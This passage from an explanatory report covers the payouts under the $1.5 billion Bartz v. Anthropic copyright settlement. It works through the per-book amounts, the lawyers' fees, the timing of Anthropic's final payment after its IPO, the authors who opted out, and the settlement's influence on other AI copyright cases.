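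Payments went out that week. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Verge, reported that the novelist Courtney Milan had confirmed receiving one. *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (Entangled Text, 2026) reported that the first instalment was reaching authors and that Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, was giving its writers the money for about 400 works. The publisher could have kept all of that money because it had commissioned the works under contracts that made it the sole owner.

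Bloomsbury received £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). The publisher had earlier said that 14,087 of its titles were on the Works List. Half of the first instalment for that many books would be about $15.5 million, so Bloomsbury received roughly 60% of this simple estimate. Disputed shares, unclaimed books, or books whose authors had regained their rights could explain the gap.

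Faisal wrote that the first round covered nearly 450,000 works. That is the number claimed, including works still in dispute, so the number paid for in November must have been lower. The Authors Guild expected the administrator to pay in December for books held up by simple errors or by disagreements between two publishers. Authors and publishers who disagree with each other will have to wait for the special master.

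### What one author receives

In the end, owners claimed 449,731 works, or 93.2% of the list. The 9,241 books added after mid-April lowered the total for each of the other books by about $66.

Class counsel published their calculation of the first instalment. They started with the $1.083 billion they expected to have in the fund by mid-November and subtracted 70% of their fee, all of their approved expenses, the three service awards and the whole $18.22 million reserve for future costs. About $991 million remained, which comes to $2,203.56 per work.

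Only the other 30% of the fee, about $30.5 million, should come out of Anthropic's final payment. Excluding interest, that leaves $419.5 million for the second instalment, or about $933 per work. The table shows the amounts for one book whose author and publisher split the payment equally.

| | Whole book | Author's half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the $1.5 billion | $3,335.33 | $1,667.66 |
| Interest expected by mid-November | + $73.38 | + $36.69 |
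| Class counsel's fee | − $225.83 | − $112.91 |
| Expenses, service awards and reserve | − $46.47 | − $23.24 |
| **Total** | **$3,136.41** | **$1,568.20** |
| First instalment | $2,203.56 | $1,101.78 |
| Second instalment | $932.85 | $466.42 |

The total matches the figure of about $3,100 that Veltman (2026) gave in July in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. The second instalment could be somewhat larger, because Anthropic owes interest on its last payment and the administrator may not spend the whole reserve. It would be smaller if the judge accepted many late claims, but class counsel reported only a few requests. A self-published author who owns all the rights receives the amounts in the middle column.

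Class counsel planned to take about $64 million of their fee from the first distribution, in proportion to what Anthropic had paid in. They had promised Alsup that they would collect the fee in step with payments to owners. Under this plan, the lawyers could collect 70% of their fee, less the 10% holdback, before the owners of books still in dispute received anything.

### The last $450 million

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which brought the deadline for its final payment forward from September 2027 to about 19 December 2026. The Authors Guild expects the second instalment to follow soon after the money arrives.

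The listing also largely removed the risk that Anthropic couldn't pay, which had worried class member Bond. The entire settlement is less than 2% of the share sale reported in Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Objectors who called the payout small for such a company may find that comparison persuasive, though Anthropic was still losing money when the two sides agreed on the amount.

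### The authors who left

According to press reports in July 2026, roughly 100 authors and publishers, including Esquivel and Jordi Castells, had left the class and were pursuing their own claims.

The best-known of these authors is John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. In December 2025 he and five other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, accusing them of copying books from pirate libraries to build their AI models. They chose not to bring a class action because they believe class settlements let AI companies resolve valuable claims too cheaply.

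Owners withdrew 1,802 works from the class on time. At the maximum of $150,000 a work, which Carreyrou's group is seeking, damages for all of them would total about $270 million. The total would be $54 million at the ordinary maximum of $30,000 and $1.4 million at the $750 minimum. None of these sums would endanger Anthropic now, so an author could more easily collect a large award, but the company can also afford to fight each case for years.

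Suing separately has some advantages. Those who left the class can use the evidence that the court unsealed in January 2026, and they don't have to share a fixed fund with hundreds of thousands of others. They can also claim damages for past training, a right that class members gave up, although another judge may well find Alsup's reasoning on fair use persuasive.

Authors who opted out of the settlement will have to prove infringement themselves, and wilfulness too if they want the highest awards. They can't simply rely on Judge Alsup's rejection of fair use for the pirated library, because the settlement ended the case before a jury could reach a verdict.

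They will also have to pay their lawyers. If a lawyer takes 40% of any award, a fairly common share, an owner who left needs an average award of about $5,200 a book to end up with the $3,136 that the settlement pays. That average includes the chance of getting nothing, so an owner with a 50% chance of winning would need about $10,500 a book from a win. This is far below the maximum, so leaving was a reasonable gamble for someone with a good lawyer. But more than half of the awards in the study that class counsel cited were below $6,000.

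In late November 2026, another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries, Faisal reported. To sue Anthropic over its past downloads, a plaintiff must have left the *Bartz* class or own a book that was never on the list.

### What the approval means for other cases

The approval binds Anthropic and the class, but a district court's decision is not binding precedent for other judges, even within that court. Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about training on pirated books. He ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market, but he criticised Alsup for dismissing the danger that AI models could flood the market with competing works.

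Martínez-Olguín did not decide who was right about fair use, and the settlement ended any chance that the Ninth Circuit would review Alsup's rulings in this case. The authors can no longer appeal his ruling on training, and Anthropic can no longer appeal his rulings on the pirated library or class certification, so courts will have to resolve those questions in other cases.

Two candidate cases were still before the same district court in the summer of 2026. In one, authors are suing over models made by MosaicML, which Databricks bought. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and a technology industry group gave the court their views in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). In the other, *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics. EFF filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier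 Foundation* (2026) there too. The *Bartz* settlement doesn't protect Anthropic in that case, because it covers only the books on the Works List.

The $3,000 figure may influence other cases even though it isn't binding. Judges often compare a proposed class settlement with earlier ones, as Alsup did with the failed Google Books deal. If another AI company offered authors $500 a book, objectors could cite the $3,000 figure. Lawyers on both sides can also use it as a starting point in private negotiations. Jurors are less likely to hear about it, because the federal rules of evidence generally bar lawyers from using a settlement to prove what a disputed claim is worth.

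The price of $3,000 a book reflected a certified class's claims over pirated books, with a trial near. Neither judge found that a book was worth that much for training, so Faisal goes too far in calling $3,000 a "court-recognised number" for the value of AI training data. A company that had bought its books, or that faced only individual lawsuits, would have much less reason to pay that much.

Judges can also borrow Martínez-Olguín's approach to fees. She refused to award a percentage of a very large fund and used a multiplier of 3.75 instead. The Ninth Circuit could adopt or reject part of her reasoning in the excluded firms' appeals. If it publishes its opinion, every federal district court in the circuit will have to follow what it holds about paying lawyers whom the judge never appointed.
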